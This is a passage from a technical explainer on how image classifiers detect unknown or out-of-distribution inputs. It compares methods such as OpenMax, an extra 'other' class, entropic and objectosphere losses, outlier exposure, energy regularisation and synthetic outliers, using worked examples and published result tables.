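| Class | Images | Softmax confidence | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 1,658 | 66.9% | 14.0% |
| Dog | 3,957 | 59.9% | 37.4% |
| Fox | 42,347 | 81.6% | 56.6% |
| Cattle | 567,679 | 79.4% | 86.5% |

With OpenMax, the system almost never reported wolves, although the classifier labelled 91% of them correctly without rejection. Part of the difference may come from strictness, because OpenMax also rejected more of the unknown animals (93%, compared with 89% for softmax confidence). The number of images doesn't fully explain the difference either, because foxes lost 25 percentage points despite having over 40,000 images, and the 1,658 wolf images are more than ImageNet has for a typical class.

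Huo and colleagues' method also uses class means, but it checks whether the distances to those means and the softmax probabilities favour the same classes, instead of fitting a separate curve to each class's most distant members. It kept an accuracy of 84.8% on wolves, with an AUROC of about 95% for the Swedish classifier.

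## Training classifiers with examples of unknown objects

Most of the thresholds in the last two sections are applied to networks trained only on known objects. Developers can also collect pictures of other objects and include them in training. This usually improves detection, but how much depends on how closely those objects resemble the unknown ones that turn up later.

### An extra class for everything else

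Softmax has no option for "none of these", so developers can add one. They gather photographs of things such as chairs, bottles and clouds, label them all "other", and train a classifier with one more output. If the chair from the worked example gets a logit of 4.0 for "other", the exponentials add up to 74.01 instead of 19.41. "Other" then has a probability of 0.74, and the probability of "dog" falls from 0.69 to 0.18.

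The "other" class is broader than any known class, though, because its members share nothing except that they aren't cats, dogs or trucks. Its training images are a tiny sample of what it should contain. Dhamija and colleagues point out that the extra class requires all unknown images to have feature vectors in one region, even those that resemble a known class. When they trained a digit classifier with letters as the extra class, most Devanagari characters fell in the region for that class, but many still overlapped with the digits.

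*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a small test of a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The "other" class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not reliably for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The extra class can also be too large. In *LORD*, Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023) trained a face classifier on 610 people with three photographs each, and put 1,070 photographs of strangers in a single "unknown" class. That class was over 350 times the size of any other. The network labelled most of the test faces "unknown", including some of people it had been trained to recognise.

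### Training for an even split

Dhamija and colleagues proposed training with unknown images but without an extra output. Their entropic open-set loss treats the two kinds of training image differently:

known image of class y: −ln p_y

unknown image: −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k

The second line is lowest when each of the K known classes has a probability of 1/K. The table gives this penalty for the unknown images of the fox and the chair from earlier examples. The classifier labeled the fox with high confidence and the chair with less confidence.

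| Prediction | Cat | Dog | Truck | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.0001 | 4.35 |
| Chair | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 1.57 |
| Even split | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The slope of the penalty with respect to each logit is p_k − 1/K. For the fox, this is 0.65 for dog, −0.32 for cat and −0.33 for truck, so a training step lowers the dog logit and raises the other two. After enough of these steps, a threshold on softmax confidence should reject most foxes like the ones in training.

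Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich also proposed outlier exposure in 2018. It uses the same penalty, multiplied by a weight, and its training unknowns are a large and varied set of images. Developers often apply it to a classifier they have already trained, and they have to choose the weight carefully. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) found that a high weight combined with a high learning rate pushed the network towards giving every class equal probability on known images too.

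An even split doesn't require a short feature vector, because a long one also gives equal logits if it favours no class. Dhamija and colleagues considered this unstable, since a small change in the features could then produce a confident label. Their objectosphere loss therefore adds a term for the length of the feature vector, again with a weight:

known image: max(ξ − ‖f‖, 0)²

unknown image: ‖f‖²

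With a minimum length ξ of 10, a dog image whose feature vector has length 7 adds 9 to the loss before weighting, and one whose vector has length 12 adds nothing. The chair's vector, (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), adds 5.25, and only a vector of zeros would add nothing. Dhamija and colleagues prove that only the zero vector minimizes the loss for an unknown image, provided the final layer has no biases. With biases, they would determine the label when every feature is zero.

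They tested each method at a threshold where it accepted 1% of the unknown test images. The table shows the share of known images that each method accepted and labelled correctly.

| Known classes | Training unknowns | Test unknowns | Softmax, no unknowns in training | Extra class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Letters | Devanagari | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
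| Digits | Letters | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of CIFAR-100 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% | 51% |

Multiplying the softmax confidence by the feature length raised the last two objectosphere results to 43% and 55%. A network trained with the entropic loss did worse on house numbers than one trained without any unknown images. The choice of training unknowns mattered for digits too. Training with letters helped the network reject photographs, but training with photographs didn't help it reject letters. Photographs are so unlike digits that training with them probably does little to help the network distinguish digits from similar shapes.

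### Energy regularisation and the most popular labels

Energy regularisation applies the same idea to the energy score, ln Σ e^(z_k). Training pushes the scores of known images above one limit and those of unknown images below another. For a score s, the penalties with the limits that Choi and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 are:

known image: max(0, 23 − s)²

unknown image: max(0, s − 5)²

An unknown image with a score of 8 has a penalty of 9, whichever label the classifier would give it. Choi and colleagues argue that the penalty should depend on the label because unknown images get some labels much more often than others, as their tallies showed.

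Their balanced version starts by running the unknown images through the trained classifier and counting the labels. The share of unknown images with label k is P_k. They raise each share to a power γ and rescale the results to sum to one, which makes the differences milder when γ is below 1. Each unknown image then gets a number Z, the average of these adjusted shares weighted by the image's class probabilities:

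Z = Σ_k p_k P_k (with the adjusted shares)

balanced penalty: Z · max(0, s − 5 + αZ)²

The printed formula has the sign inside the maximum reversed, which would penalise the wrong images. A popular label raises the penalty in two ways, through a lower limit and a higher weight. On CIFAR10-LT, with γ at 0.75, the share for "airplane" falls from 25.0% to 21.2% and the share for "horse" rises from 2.3% to 3.5%. With α at 10, an unknown image with a score of 8 has a penalty of 5.5 if the network classifies it as an airplane with full confidence and 0.40 if it classifies it as a horse with full confidence, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

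The next table gives the average AUROC on six sets of unknown images.

| Training set | Softmax, no unknowns in training | Outlier exposure | Energy regularisation | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.25% | 95.68% | 96.77% | 96.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.14% | 82.76% | 85.84% | 85.85% |
| CIFAR10-LT | 74.55% | 85.04% | 91.92% | 92.56% |
| CIFAR100-LT | 61.17% | 68.68% | 76.40% | 77.75% |

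The last three columns come from networks that saw unknown images only in a final round of training. (The 89.8% given earlier for outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT came from using it from the start of training.) Balancing made almost no difference when the classes were equal in size, even though unknown images were spread very unevenly across the labels there too. On CIFAR-100, the chosen γ was only 0.025. "Man" received about 80 times as many unknown images as "oak tree", but its adjusted share was just 12% higher, so the balanced loss barely differed from the ordinary one.

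The gains on the long-tailed sets are small, but they seem to come from the label counts. When Choi and colleagues reversed the method, penalising the least popular labels most, AUROC on CIFAR10-LT fell to 90.75%, below that of ordinary energy regularisation, and accuracy on known classes fell from 74.5% to 64.2%. But balancing lowered AUROC from 61.2% to 59.4% when CIFAR100-LT was the known data and CIFAR-10 the unknown.

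It is less clear whether balancing stops classifiers from favoring popular labels for unknown objects. In a test on street scenes, Choi and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of known and unknown pixels for each label, and found the largest improvements for popular labels such as "road". But they multiplied each gap by the number of unknown pixels with that label, so popular labels would show the largest improvements even if every gap had grown equally. They didn't publish a new tally of labels after balanced training.

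### When the test unknowns are different

A test can make these methods look better than they are if its unknown images resemble those used in training. Wang and colleagues found that one commonly used set of 300,000 web pictures overlapped well with the unknown test images in feature space. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard set of tests, keeps the unknown images used for training strictly separate from those used for testing, though images in the two groups can still be similar.

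Koch and colleagues measured the difference by testing each classifier both with and without the unknown classes it had seen in training, alongside new ones. When the test included both kinds, training with unknown images raised the share of correctly accepted known images by up to 30 percentage points. When all the test unknowns were new, the gains were generally smaller, and a nearest-neighbour classifier on CIFAR-100 did worse than it had without the extra training images. The entropic loss still helped the neural networks.

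*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a similar limit for outlier exposure. A CIFAR-10 network trained with photographs of other objects became better at rejecting most new kinds of object, but no better at rejecting handwritten digits. It also lost over 10% of its accuracy on known objects in changed conditions. A network trained to be unsure about anything unusual may well be unsure about known objects that look unusual, such as a dog in a raincoat.

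Shah's results are a counterexample to the argument against the extra class. He fine-tuned a small network to recognise healthy apple leaves and four apple leaf diseases, using 1,600 photographs of miscellaneous objects as training examples of unknowns. He then tested it on three unrelated datasets. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
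| Separate yes-or-no output per class | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy regularisation | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the softmax figure for flowers is 58%.) The comparison somewhat favours the extra class. The network with that class used the yes-or-no outputs, which already helped without any unknown images, and it started from general ImageNet weights, whereas outlier exposure and energy regularisation started from the finished leaf classifier. Still, its result was nearly perfect on images unlike those in training, probably because all the known classes are apple leaves, so a network can separate them from almost everything else by checking for a leaf. Shah didn't test leaves with an unfamiliar disease, which would pass that check.

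Training with unknown objects helps less on ImageNet, whose known classes are far more varied than CIFAR-10's. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 14% for outlier exposure and 18% for energy regularisation, against 52% for softmax confidence from a classifier trained without unknown objects. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 62%, 67% and 75%. A recent variant of the Mahalanobis distance reached 50% on ImageNet without using unknown objects in training, even though its classifier was less accurate.

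Their own method, RecOE, does better. It learns two sets of directions in feature space, one for how known images vary and one for how the training unknowns vary. A new image counts as known if the first set reproduces its feature vector with less error than the second. Its FPR95 was 4% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on ImageNet. The advantage on ImageNet came from unknowns close to the known classes, of which RecOE accepted 41% and the Mahalanobis variant accepted 71%. RecOE accepted slightly more of the distant unknowns (31% against 28%).

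RecOE's training unknowns for ImageNet came from ImageNet-21K, which has thousands of categories covering a wide range of objects. In another test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as training unknowns. FPR95 was 64% for RecOE and 69% for outlier exposure. The known classes also changed, so the narrower choice of unknowns may not explain the whole difference between the two tests.

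### Synthetic unknowns

Some developers make unknown images from the known classes instead of collecting real ones. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that even carefully chosen real images may miss the unknowns closest to the known classes. Synthetic images can lie just outside those classes.

The simplest method, used by Koch and colleagues, is to average the feature vectors of two images from different classes and label the result "unknown". But the average of a cat and a truck may fall among the vectors for dogs, and training on it would teach the classifier to reject dogs. Koch and colleagues therefore discarded mixtures too close to any class centre. This filter made the method work for the nearest-neighbour classifier, whose AUROC rose by up to 3.4 percentage points over ordinary training, but neural networks gained little from it and sometimes did worse. For the Extreme Value Machine, unfiltered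 mixtures worked at least as well as real unknown images.

*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) describes two more elaborate methods. VOS fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, draws 10,000 points from it and keeps the least likely one as an example of an unknown object. During training, the classifier learns to separate these points from known objects by their energy. In a system that finds and labels objects in photographs, VOS had an FPR95 of 48%, compared with 57% for the plain energy score. Putting the same synthetic points in an extra class gave 65%, which was worse than not using them. Outlier exposure with real images did slightly better than VOS, with an AUROC of 90.2% against 88.7%.

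VOS uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so it ignores differences in their spread. For classes A and B from the section on probability models, the least likely of 10,000 points would typically lie about 11 units from the class mean. That is 11 of A's standard deviations but fewer than 3 of B's. The synthetic unknowns would therefore lie far from the real members of A, the tight class, but close to real members of B, the broad one.

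The second method, Dream-OOD, takes the feature vectors of known images at the edge of their class, moves them further out, and uses a diffusion model (an image generator) to turn them into pictures. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes, its average FPR95 was 39%, compared with 48% for softmax confidence and 41% for the best method without synthetic images. Generating pictures of 900 other ImageNet categories gave 44%, so images near the known classes were more useful than images of arbitrary objects.

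Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, push feature vectors just across the boundary between two classes, then generate images from them. They report an average FPR95 of about 11% on CIFAR-100, compared with 40% for the best earlier method. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model to edit photographs of known objects step by step until the objects become unknown. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) trains an "other" class on synthetic images by giving them all one extra label.

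The results for synthetic unknowns come from each method's developers and vary a lot between test sets. Dream-OOD accepted 24% of unknown plants and animals but 54% of textures. A nearest-neighbour score, which used no unknown images in training, accepted only 13% of the textures. *GOOD* (2025), which also generates unknowns with a diffusion model, acknowledges that the generator's training may limit their variety. Pictures made by altering known objects may therefore help a classifier reject unknown animals without helping it reject textures.
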